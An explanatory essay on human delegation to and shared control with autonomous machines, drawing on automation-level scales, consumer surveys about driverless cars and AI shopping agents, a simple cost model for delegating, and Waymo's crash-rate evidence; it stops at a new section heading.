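# Why people delegate some tasks to autonomous machines and resist sharing direct control with them

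## Direct control, supervision and delegation

People can operate a machine by hand, set it a goal and check on its progress, or give it a whole job and wait for the result. Researchers in human factors engineering, the study of how people work with technical systems, have been classifying these arrangements for decades. People seem content to let a Mars rover pick its own path or software place a household order, yet uneasy about letting a car drive them. Surveys provide evidence about whether they do feel this way. Explaining the contrast, if it is real, requires specifying what the person gives up in each case, because "control" can mean several things.

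In direct control, a person steers a machine moment by moment and corrects it based on what they see and feel. For example, a driver in a bend turns the wheel, notices that the car is running wide, and turns a little further. Engineers call this cycle of acting, observing the effect and correcting the next action a feedback loop, and the driver repeats it many times before the road straightens.

In supervisory control, a person sets goals and checks results while a computer handles the moment-by-moment control. For example, an operator might tell a rover to reach a point 100 metres away. A computer on the rover turns the wheels, detects rocks and steers round them, and after the drive the operator looks at pictures to see where the rover is. If the rover is on Mars, radio signals take minutes to travel each way, so the operator works under a long feedback delay (the time between an action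 and when someone can observe its effect).

Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, compares supervisory control to the relationship between a human supervisor and a human subordinate. The supervisor passes down goals, constraints, plans and suggestions, and receives reports of progress and difficulty, with raw sensor data on request. The definition doesn't depend on distance. Supervisory control helped engineers work around time delay, but Sheridan adds that it also helped on links without delay, when a mechanical arm had to avoid a collision or keep its grip by reacting faster than its distant operator could. *Human control of AI systems* breaks the supervisor's work into five steps, which fit the rover well: plan the drive, program it into the computer, monitor it, intervene when the drive has finished or gone wrong, and learn something for next time.

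Finally, a person tells software to reorder detergent when the bottle runs low. The software picks the shop, the pack size and the day, perhaps within a price limit. This is delegation, which means handing a task to a machine that chooses the steps itself, within limits the person has set. A shopping agent is software that searches for, chooses or buys goods on a person's behalf.

Delegation and supervisory control overlap. The rover's operator delegates the choice of path and supervises the drive, while the householder delegates the purchase and may not supervise at all until the parcel arrives. Both rely on a machine that is autonomous in some sense, and Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish two senses in *Coactive Design*. Self-sufficiency is the ability to do the task without help. It may hold only in some settings; for example, a robot may be able to find its own way around an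 office but nowhere else. Self-directedness is freedom from outside constraint, which for a robot usually means freedom from human intervention. A machine may have either without the other, since people may not let it work alone on a job it can do, or may leave it alone with a job it does badly.

Suppose the car in the bend has a system that steers as well. The driver and the system now act on the same wheel, and if the system stops steering, she has a second or two to notice. In tightly coupled control like this, a person and a machine act on the same fast process at once, or must be ready to swap within seconds. Engineers call it sharing control when both work on the task together and trading control when one hands it to the other. They call the switch from machine control back to a human driver or operator a takeover. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025)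 says that a system that shares control must detect when to intervene and when to defer, and adapt to the situation and to the state of the human. Johnson and colleagues borrow a comparison from music. A musician plays the same notes in a duet as when performing the piece alone, but the work is quite different because each player's next move depends on the other's.

### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people at the surface could operate vehicles and mechanical arms on the seabed, and how much of that work a computer might take on. The scale's ten levels describe how a decision passes gradually from person to computer. *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles Augmented Reactive Mission-Motion Planning Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) lists all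 ten in order, and the table paraphrases them.

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing from the shortlist |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Taking it up or not |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Giving consent |
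| 6 | Acts automatically after a limited time for a veto | Objecting in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Finding out afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it so decides | Perhaps nothing |
| 10 | Decides and acts on everything, ignoring the person | Nothing |

The scale's wording has changed over the years. According to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), the person at the lowest levels of the 1978 original did the whole job until the computer carried out the decision, so even those levels involved a computer.

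The scale works well for purchases because a purchase has a clear moment of commitment. Software that finds the detergent and then waits for a person to tap "buy" is at level 5. That wait is an approval step, a point at which the machine must wait for a person's consent before it commits to an action. Software that buys the detergent and then sends a receipt is at level 7. The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters because a person who does nothing gets no detergent at level 5 but receives it and is charged for it at level 6.

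The scale works badly for the driver in the bend, because steering requires continuous small corrections, with no pause for a computer to propose an option and a person to approve it. The scale also leaves out time, except for the limited time for a veto at level 6. Two machines can be at the same level even if one operator sees each effect at once and the other waits twenty minutes.

Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), has a different objection to the scale, which he calls "mind-limiting" because its single dimension treats any gain in automation as a loss of human control. He would measure the two separately and aim for designs with a high degree of both. He also notes an earlier refinement by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), who split automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting on the decision. A shopping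 agent might do all the searching and comparing but leave the decision to its user, and a single number describes that arrangement poorly.

### Six levels of driving automation

The usual reference for cars is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard the engineering association first issued in 2014. Hancock, in *Driving Into the Future* (2020), attributes much of the thinking behind its levels of automation to Sheridan, but leaves others to trace the exact connection. The levels divide up what SAE International calls the dynamic driving task: steering, managing speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, and planning manoeuvres. The task does not include deciding where and when to go.

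| Level | Name | Who steers and manages speed | Who watches the road | Who copes when the system cannot continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who must stay ready |
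| 4 | High driving automation | System, under set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System, wherever a typical driver could drive | System | System |

Responsibility for watching the road passes from the driver to the system between levels 2 and 3. At level 2, the system steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and stay ready to act. This is supervised automation. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the system issues a request, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. Both arrangements are tightly coupled in the sense given above. This coupling ends at level 4, where the person is a passenger and the system brings the car to a stable stop if something fails. A robotaxi, a driverless car for hire that its passengers do not supervise, is a level 4 vehicle if it works only within a set area.

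SAE International assigns an automation level to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can move through several levels on a single trip. The level describes the roles that the design gives the driver and the system, regardless of what they actually do. Someone who stops watching the road under adaptive cruise control is still the driver, and someone who falls asleep at level 3 is still the person who is supposed to take over. A higher level does not mean a better system, because the standard does not rank the levels by merit.

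### Three meanings of control

SAE International deliberately avoids using the word "control" on its own because its technical, legal and popular meanings differ. Saying that a driver "does not have control" may wrongly suggest that humans have lost all authority over the car. The word covers at least three things that need separate names.

People can have three kinds of control over a machine. The first is moving it, for example by steering, braking or working a joystick. The second is being able to stop it. The third is deciding what it is for, which in a car means deciding whether, when and where to travel. A robotaxi passenger doesn't have the first kind, but she chooses the destination and may well be able to stop the car. SAE International describes driverless vehicles in which a passenger can pull an emergency lever to make the system head for the shoulder or stop where it is. The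 operator of a distant rover is in much the same position, except that a command to stop takes time to reach the rover. A householder whose detergent is ordered automatically chose the goal of clean laundry and can cancel the order until it ships.

Stopping the machine can also differ from taking it over. Up to level 3 of driving automation, the system must disengage immediately when the driver or standby user asks it to. At levels 4 and 5, it may delay. SAE International gives the example of cars that travel close together in a high-speed convoy. A person who asks to drive may have to wait until the system has taken the car out of the convoy, because human drivers may be unable to drive safely with such small gaps.

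Authority over purpose can also be divided. The operator of a ride-hailing or delivery fleet sets the fleet's aims but may automate the timing, the routes and even the choice of destinations.

All three meanings of control concern what a person can bring about, whereas the sense of agency is an experience. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) defines it as the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, outside events. Someone could have a good deal of control in any of the three meanings and still feel very little of it.

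### Three explanations and a difficulty

Three explanations of the contrast between the rover or the detergent and the car deserve a hearing.

- **Performance.** People hand over a task when they believe the machine does it well enough, and hold on to it when they doubt that.
- **Responsibility.** People hand over a task when it is clear who will answer for the machine's errors, and resist when they might themselves bear responsibility (being rightly blamed or credited for an outcome) or liability (having to answer for it in law) for something the machine did.
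- **Feedback.** People hand over a task when they can check and correct the results at their own pace, and resist when they would have to spot and correct an error within seconds.

Two other explanations compete with these. One is that people value control for its own sake. The other is that the contrast between delegating tasks and sharing control is partly an illusion, because nobody leaves remote machines completely unsupervised.

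The three opening cases cannot show why people delegate some tasks and resist sharing control of others, because their errors differ in severity, speed and reversibility all at once. An error by the car in the bend can kill the driver and anyone coming the other way. An error by the rover can mean the loss of an expensive machine, and an error with the detergent costs a few pounds. The car's errors unfold in about a second, while the rover moves slowly and the detergent order can wait overnight. The householder can return the wrong bottle, but a crash cannot be undone, and a rover stuck in sand may stay there.

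The people who delegate differ as well. The rover's operators are trained staff acting for an organisation, and they have nobody on site who could drive it instead. The driver is a private person who sits inside the machine, can already do the job and probably thinks she does it well, while the householder is giving up a chore.

So each explanation easily fits all three cases. Performance, responsibility and feedback all predict that people will delegate buying detergent, because the software is good enough at it, the shop will probably refund a mistake, and there is plenty of time to notice one. All three explanations can also predict reluctance in the bend. Only cases in which these features vary separately can distinguish the explanations. A robotaxi passenger faces the same speed and danger as a driver with supervised automation, but has no duty to watch the road. A shopping agent that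 buys a non-refundable plane ticket puts nobody in danger, but its user may be unable to undo the purchase.

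## What people say they would hand over

Few people told pollsters in 2026 that they wanted to hand over either the detergent or the car completely, so the contrast between the two may be smaller than it seems.

### Riding in a driverless car

The most reliable American figures come from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a nationally representative survey of 5,119 US adults that Pew ran on its own panel from 17 to 23 February. It asked, "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?" Only 7% said extremely or very comfortable, 16% somewhat comfortable, 28% not too comfortable and 43% not at all comfortable, while 5% were not sure. The margin of error is 1.6 percentage points. The 5% who had ridden in a driverless car were far more comfortable with the idea than the rest, and nearly everyone else was guessing how they would feel.

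YouGov, a polling company, has since asked people in eight countries how comfortable they would feel riding in a self-driving car. Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* reports the results without sample sizes or dates. In Britain, 20% said they would feel very or fairly comfortable and 73% said they would feel uncomfortable. In the United States, 31% were comfortable and 63% uncomfortable. In France, Germany, Italy and Spain, between 26% and 30% were comfortable. Opinion was almost evenly split in Poland, with 39% comfortable and 41% uncomfortable, and in Singapore, with 43% comfortable and 44% uncomfortable.

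Auto Express describes the 73% figure for Britain as the share uncomfortable with allowing the cars on the road, but its table is about riding in one. People can refuse to ride in one without wanting to stop others from doing so. In January, YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 British adults the two questions separately.

The amount of control people give up does not easily explain the national differences. Passengers in Singapore give up as much steering as passengers in Britain, yet the share who are comfortable with it is more than twice as high. Singaporeans also think more highly of the technology, and 62% expect it to become more skilled than human drivers one day. But Britons also lean towards that view, according to Auto Express, and most are still uncomfortable, so people can expect machines to drive better eventually without trusting them now.

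In October 2025, YouGov also asked 1,000 British adults which taxi they would take if cost and convenience were equal. 85% chose one with a human driver and 6% chose a driverless one. When YouGov gave 1,002 US adults the same choice in August 2025, the split was 78% to 9%. Passengers don't steer a taxi in either case, so those who chose a human driver can't have been protecting their own direct control. They wanted a person in charge, perhaps because they think a person drives better, want somebody to talk to or blame, or want the driver to keep the job.

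Concern about jobs may well explain some of the reluctance to ride in driverless vehicles. More than 60% of Britons in the eight-country poll expected these vehicles to have a negative effect on jobs, and Auto Express ranks jobs above safety as a British concern. This worry is separate from control, since someone could be happy to let a computer drive and still turn down the ride for the driver's sake. It also extends beyond cars. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that majorities in most of nine countries expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. The eight-country poll doesn't show how many people would refuse a ride because they expect harm to jobs.

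A survey by Quotezone, an insurance comparison site, produced a different list of worries. Peters reports in *Public scepticism grows as UK prepares for driverless cars by 2026* that 66% of the 1,000 adults surveyed had a negative opinion of driverless cars. According to GB News' *Motorists back away from self-driving cars*, nearly a quarter of these opponents named safety as their biggest fear, 18% named technical failures, 17% the lack of human control, and 11% insurance and liability. The rest named hacking, ethical dilemmas or cost. So about two in five opponents worried most about the machine's performance, and fewer than one in five about the lack of human control. Jobs don't appear among the worries, probably because they weren't a possible answer. A worry's rank depends partly on which other answers the pollster offers, and an insurance site has an obvious reason to include insurance.

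All these questions describe a car with no driver, so they are about delegation. The answers are poor evidence of attitudes to supervised automation, and they can't show that people dislike sharing control more than giving it up.

### Letting software buy things

Three of the shopping surveys asked how much of a purchase consumers would let software handle. If people readily delegated purchases, the results of the shopping surveys should be very different from those of the car surveys.

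Gartner (2026), which sells research and advice to businesses, surveyed 322 US consumers in January and published the results without the wording of the questions. PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 5,241 consumers in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates early in the year for its *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026). Visa Acceptance Solutions, a Visa company that serves merchants, commissioned the index, and PYMNTS kept editorial control. *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 25,590 consumers in 16 countries by Accenture, a consultancy that advises retailers on AI.

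| Survey | What the software would do | Share willing |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner | Narrow the choice of household supplies | 31% |
| Gartner | Narrow the choice of personal electronics | 28% |
| Gartner | Make the purchase decision, in the most favourable category | 11% |
| PYMNTS Intelligence | Search and compare products | 56% |
| PYMNTS Intelligence | Use saved payment details | 35% |
| PYMNTS Intelligence | Act with full autonomy | 6% |
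| Wright and colleagues | Carry out specific instructions, such as reordering or returning goods | 74% |
| Wright and colleagues | Choose what to buy, with the person approving payment | 32% |
| Wright and colleagues | Start and complete purchases within set limits | 9% |

In every survey, support falls as the software gets closer to spending money. Only 6% to 11% of respondents would let it buy entirely on its own, even for cheap household goods. In Accenture's survey, 8.6% were open to fully autonomous buying of groceries, medicines and cleaning products.

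The type of purchase made much less difference than the amount of authority given to the agent. Accenture found that the share of people willing to let an agent buy fully autonomously ranged from 7.0% for flights and hotels to 12.5% for recurring services such as insurance and utilities. Willingness varied far more with authority, falling from 74% for an agent that follows instructions to 9% for one that buys by itself. Wright and colleagues think people hand over choices that feel like a hassle and keep the ones that carry personal meaning. One person they interviewed in Hong Kong would let an agent buy detergent and even plane tickets, but wanted to pick the hotel room and the airline seat.

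Gartner's figures are low even for narrowing the options, which corresponds to level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Experience with the tools may be part of the reason. In a separate Gartner survey of 846 US consumers in November and December 2025, 54% of those who had used AI on a recent shopping trip said they had to double-check all the information it gave them, and 62% said the information had wasted their time.

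### How the answer can be 6% or 70%

Other surveys report far more willingness. PYMNTS alone has published figures that look impossible to reconcile. In its Visa-sponsored index, 6% of consumers grant an agent full autonomy. PYMNTS's *43% of Retailers Are Piloting AI Shopping Agents*, which describes work with the payments company Worldpay, reports that 45% are comfortable letting agents complete purchases. PYMNTS's *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping* takes its figure from a survey of 2,299 US adults.

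Much of the spread comes from the wording. "Completing" a purchase could mean choosing a product and paying for it, or just filling in the address after the shopper has chosen, and "shopping" could mean only looking. Crowdfund Insider's *Agentic Commerce* reports that 41% of consumers are open to AI "handling" their groceries, nearly five times the share Accenture found for autonomous buying of routine goods. But an agent that only drafts a shopping list arguably handles the groceries too. Respondents have to guess whether they would get to approve the order, and surveys that vary the approval step get very different answers.

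Survey results also depend on how pollsters add up answers. The Visa-sponsored survey that produced the 6% also produced a figure of 61% from the same consumers. PYMNTS showed them eleven circumstances in which an agent might place an order automatically, such as a price falling below a limit they had set or a hard-to-find item coming into stock. No more than 22% accepted any single circumstance, so the 61% seems to count everyone who accepted at least one. Someone who would let an agent buy a rare record, but nothing else, would count towards the 61% and still refuse full autonomy.

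The overall result also depends on which countries are polled. PYMNTS Intelligence found that 31% of Americans would never allow autonomous ordering, compared with 12% of Brazilians and 9% of people in the United Arab Emirates, so a poll of the United States alone would have found more resistance.

Visa, Worldpay and Accenture may have an incentive to publish high numbers, since all three stand to earn money if retailers prepare for shopping agents, but the lowest figure in the group comes from a survey that Visa paid for. Commercial interest shows more clearly in the choice of headline. Accenture's report opens with the finding that 74% of consumers would trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them, and gives the 9% who would let an agent buy autonomously a paragraph later. The effect of sponsorship remains a guess, because nobody here has put an identical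 question to similar people under two different sponsors. PYMNTS's 6% and 61% do directly show the effect of wording and counting.

People can also say they would delegate a task without ever having to do it. Chain Store Age's *Consumer use of Agentic AI shopping assistants lags interest* describes surveys by the logistics company Radial in which 58% of consumers were open to placing orders through an AI assistant and 6% had done it. Some of those who were open to it but hadn't done it may not have had the chance.

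### Forty-five everyday tasks

The shopping surveys cover the stages of one activity, while *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) covers 45 activities with a single set of questions. Between April and July 2026, the university researchers surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. They recruited first among their own contacts and then through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

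The study drew five tasks from each of nine areas of life: the household, work, travel, physical health, mental health, learning, creative work, communication and personal finance. Each person rated one randomly chosen task per area. This produced 2,601 ratings and let the researchers compare each person's answers across areas. They did not formally compare individual tasks because each was rated by fewer than 60 people on average.

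The main question asked people how much of the task they would want an AI system to do, supposing it could do all of it. Answers ran from "none" (scored 0) to "the entire amount" (scored 4). The assumption that the system was capable should have removed some of the doubt about its performance. Even so, only 15.0% of ratings were for handing over the entire task, while 16.0% were for handing over none of it and the rest fell in between.

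Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, just ahead of communication at 2.37. Mental health had the lowest, at 1.51, and 31.8% of its ratings were for no automation at all. People were divided on personal finance, with 17.0% wanting to hand over the whole task and 18.7% none of it.

Travel ranked first in Wheeler and colleagues' study but last for autonomous buying in Accenture's survey, mostly because the two asked about different tasks. Wheeler and colleagues' five travel tasks were booking, tracking lost baggage, making a packing list, planning a commute and finding restaurants, and only booking necessarily involves a large payment. Accenture asked about buying flights and hotel rooms. People's willingness to delegate travel can't be judged without knowing which part of the trip the machine would handle.

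None of the 45 tasks involved driving. The closest was planning a commute, where the system would compare routes and departure times but a person would still make the journey. The survey therefore cannot show whether people who readily delegate errands would resist using a driverless car.

Wheeler and colleagues then looked for factors associated with wanting more automation. They used a regression to estimate each factor's association while holding the others constant, accounting for each person having given nine answers. They also adjusted for the area of life and for characteristics such as age, income and general attitude to AI. The table gives the main estimates. Each factor was measured on a five-point scale except prior use, which was yes or no.

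| Factor | Change in desired automation, on the 0 to 4 scale | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One point more trust in the AI agent | +0.47 | 0.42 to 0.53 |
| One point more wish for the AI to lead in a team | +0.20 | 0.14 to 0.26 |
| Having used AI for that task before | +0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| One point more expected financial savings | +0.07 | 0.03 to 0.11 |
| One point more worry about a less fulfilling life | −0.08 | −0.12 to −0.03 |
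| One point more concern about privacy | 0.00 | −0.04 to 0.04 |

Trust has by far the largest association with how much automation people want. If the relationship is linear, a person who trusts the agent completely would want 1.9 points more automation than one who doesn't trust it at all. The same comparison for expected savings gives a difference of 0.3 points. The researchers found the same pattern when they treated the answers as ranked categories.

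The coefficient is easy to overinterpret because people reported their trust and their desired automation in the same sitting, and asking "how much do you trust an AI agent to complete this task" is close to asking whether they want the agent to do it. Trust could also rest on performance, responsibility or feedback, so the coefficient is compatible with all three explanations. The questionnaire did not separately measure liability or the time available to correct an error.

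The result on fulfilment is small but more informative. Respondents rated how worried they were that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI could do the task fully, and those who worried more wanted less automation. Even a perfectly reliable machine with a generous guarantee would take away the pleasure of cooking from someone who likes to cook, and none of the three main explanations accounts for that loss.

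Respondents rated how much each task affected their long-term well-being or identity, and how much it affected people they cared about. Surprisingly, neither measure of stakes had a detectable association with desired automation once the model included trust and the other factors. High stakes may still matter by lowering trust, in which case the trust coefficient would include their effect.

People who wanted at least some automation also described in their own words how the system should do the task. Of the 2,156 usable replies, 66.2% asked for help or collaboration, 48.0% asked the system to carry out the task or take an action itself, and 25.6% asked for both. People asked for independent action more often for routine chores. Such requests appeared in 76.8% of replies about scheduling appointments, while 91.9% of replies about emotional distress asked for support or collaboration.

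Wheeler and colleagues conclude from these replies that people favour bounded autonomy, in which an AI does large parts of a task by itself while a person keeps authority at important points. One respondent wanted a system to adjust a health routine "autonomously" but wanted "to approve and review major changes". Another wanted an agent to find appointment times and ask before confirming one.

The numbers support the conclusion less firmly than the quotations do. Only 8.8% of the replies explicitly kept review, approval, choice, override or the final decision for the person. The researchers did not prompt people about approval, so many who would insist on it may not have thought to mention it. Still, the 66.2% figure for requests for help should not be read as demand for a veto. The answers to the main question are better evidence that people want limits of some kind, because 69.1% of ratings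 fell between none and all. But those ratings describe how much work people wanted to give away, which doesn't show whether they would also give away the decision.

All of the respondents had used AI, 61.9% had a positive or very positive attitude to it, and most called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it. The general public would probably be less willing to delegate than this group, which gave 15.0% of its ratings to handing over an entire task.

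### Rovers and vacuum cleaners

None of these surveys included a question about Mars. The rover side of the contrast is based on what engineers do, which is good evidence that specialists will delegate driving under particular conditions but not evidence of how the public feels.

A household comparison is the robot vacuum cleaner, which works out the layout of a room and recognises objects in its way. In the February survey, Pew Research Center found that 13% of US adults had a vacuum that uses AI and 11% had a thermostat that does. Ownership depends on price and need as well as willingness, so these figures can't be compared with the 7% who would be very comfortable in a driverless car. They do show that some households already let a slow-moving machine choose its own path.

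### The pattern left to explain

Few people wholeheartedly accept either riding in a driverless car (7% in Pew's survey) or letting a machine make purchases unaided (6% to 11%). The car figure measures comfort and the purchase figures measure permission, so they can't show which idea is less popular. They do show that most people aren't relaxed about handing over a purchase, so it is wrong to describe the public as happy to delegate errands but resistant to driverless cars.

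People accept a machine much more readily when it does only part of a task. They let software search, compare and follow instructions, but become reluctant when it would commit them to something. An explanation has to account for why so many people keep the last step for themselves even when buying detergent, where a mistake costs little and is easy to fix. It also has to account for why most taxi passengers prefer a human driver, although they wouldn't be driving in either case.

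## The performance explanation

The simplest explanation is that people hand over a task when they expect the machine to do it better than they would, or nearly as well with much less effort on their part. On this view, people are reluctant to ride in a driverless car because they doubt that it drives well enough, not because they would be giving up control, and the reluctance should disappear if the car drives better.

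### A rule for delegating

The idea can be written as a rule. Let *h* be the chance that a person gets the task wrong, *m* the chance that the machine gets it wrong and nobody catches the mistake, and *L* the loss from an error. Doing the task takes effort worth *w*, and checking the machine costs *c*. The person should delegate when

*mL* + *c* < *hL* + *w*

which is the same as

*m* < *h* + (*w* − *c*)/*L*.

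In the second form, the last term is large when errors do little harm, so it makes sense to use a machine that makes more mistakes than its user, provided it saves her trouble. As the loss from an error grows, the term shrinks towards zero and the machine has to be about as good as she is. The term is also zero, whatever the stakes, when checking takes as much effort as doing the task.

A grocery order and a mile of driving illustrate the rule. Suppose a shopper values her time at $15 an hour, takes 20 minutes to choose her groceries, and loses $10 in waste and annoyance when an order is spoiled. She spoils 2% of her orders. A shopping agent spoils 10% if nobody checks its choices, or 4% if she spends a minute looking over the basket.

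For the risk per mile, NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025. (Its projection for the first quarter of 2026 is 0.99.) Suppose a death counts as a loss of $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use when they weigh safety rules, and a mile in town takes three minutes. Both automated cars in the table have the same death rate as the average driver.

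| Arrangement | Expected loss from errors | Effort or checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries, chosen by hand | $0.20 | $5.00 | $5.20 |
| Groceries, agent with no check | $1.00 | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| Groceries, agent with a one-minute check | $0.40 | $0.25 | $0.65 |
| Groceries, agent with everything double-checked | $0.20 | $5.00 | $5.20 |
| One mile, driven by hand | $0.11 | $0.75 | $0.86 |
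| One mile, robotaxi | $0.11 | $0.00 | $0.11 |
| One mile, supervised automation | $0.11 | $0.75 | $0.86 |

The unchecked agent is worth using even though it makes five times as many mistakes as its user. It would have to get half her orders wrong before she would do better choosing the groceries herself. A quick look at the basket is still worth the effort, which may be why so many people in the shopping surveys wanted to keep the last step of even a cheap purchase for themselves. Double-checking everything, as many of the AI users in Gartner's survey said they had to, eliminates the benefit of using the agent.

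The rule gives a stranger result for driving. It favours the robotaxi, and would do so until the robotaxi was nearly eight times as deadly as the average driver, because three minutes of free time are worth more than 11 cents' worth of risk. Few people would defend that threshold, and some of the dead would be pedestrians, who gain no free time. The calculation also leaves out injuries and damage, and it treats driving purely as a chore, which many drivers would dispute.

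If convenience can't justify extra deaths, the effort terms drop out and the condition becomes *m* ≤ *h*, meaning the car must drive at least as safely as the person it replaces. Nearly the same condition applies to supervised automation, because a driver who has to watch the road the whole time saves little effort, so the only gain left is in safety.

### Mars and the road

Because of the radio delay, a human driver could avoid hitting rocks on Mars only by moving the rover a very short way at a time and waiting after each move. She would either make a huge number of errors or need a huge amount of effort to avoid them, so under the rule, the rover should find its own path. This holds even though a mistake could end the mission, because high stakes are not a reason to choose a human who is worse at the job.

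Human drivers are hard to beat on safety. A rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles is one death every 91 million miles, which would take someone driving 12,000 miles a year more than 7,000 years. A million miles without a death is therefore almost no evidence that a new system is as safe as a person. Under the rule, caution is warranted until there is better evidence.

This makes the performance explanation testable. People should become more willing to ride in a driverless car as the evidence that it drives well gets stronger, even if liability law stays the same and crashes still happen in a second. There is now a good deal of such evidence for one company's cars.

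### Waymo's crash record

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Unlike most of its competitors, it publishes the number of miles its cars drive without a human driver. Nobody can calculate a crash rate without mileage, so the record below covers only Waymo.

The company's own latest peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag deployed, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 96% fewer injury crashes of this kind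 (confidence interval 87% to 99%).

Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It calculates the human rate from police records and mileage for the counties where it operates, then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The counts in the table follow from the percentages and differences the company publishes.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
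|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |

Three crashes is a small number, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap between 3 and 58. If the human figure is exact, a 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%.

To calculate the injury figure, Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

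In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American motor insurers, released an outside check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. They had submitted the paper to a journal, but it had not been peer-reviewed when IIHS released it.

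The researchers' main difficulty was that companies must report trivial bumps that a private driver would never mention to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), they read the reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. An airbag deployment always met this test, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not. Only 22% of 736 crashes met it, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

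Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. Allowing for the uncertainty in a count of 64, the reduction would be between about 60% and 76%. For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

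The judgement about which crashes to count could have biased the result. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model apply a written version of the same test to the crash reports. The model marked 26.8% as definitely or possibly worth reporting, compared with 21.6% for the IIHS researchers. If the extra crashes were spread evenly, Waymo's rate would rise by about a quarter but still be about 60% below the human rate.

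A subtler problem is that driverless cars often have nobody inside to hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes that Jang compared and in 66% of the crashes with human drivers. Among driverless crashes with a passenger on board, the share was 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell as much as injury crashes did. This is a good reply because empty cars don't distort the count of airbag crashes.

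The IIHS researchers found that other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than into human-driven ones. This is hard to reconcile with another possible objection, that cautious cars might brake abruptly and cause others to run into them. Jerky driving could still explain an imbalance in the more serious rear-end crashes that Jang examined. In those crashes, automated cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle, whereas human drivers do each equally often.

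### Counting deaths

None of these figures shows that Waymo's cars kill fewer people. Waymo includes deaths in its count of serious crashes but doesn't test them separately, because its cars haven't driven enough miles yet.

At the national rate, even human drivers would be expected to have only about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events, a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have about a 5% chance of no deaths over that distance. So even if Waymo had been involved in no deaths, the evidence that it was safer would only just reach the usual standard of 95% confidence.

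One death would raise the distance needed to about 430 million miles, and two deaths would raise it to about 570 million. A system that halved the death rate would have to drive nearly two billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving it. More data on human drivers wouldn't help, since the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the smaller fleet.

The national rate is the wrong comparison because it includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's published comparison covers city streets. A fair local rate might be higher or lower, which would change the distance needed.

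Serious injuries can partly substitute for deaths as a measure of safety because they are common enough to count. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but Waymo built both the software and the test.

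### How much safer is safe enough?

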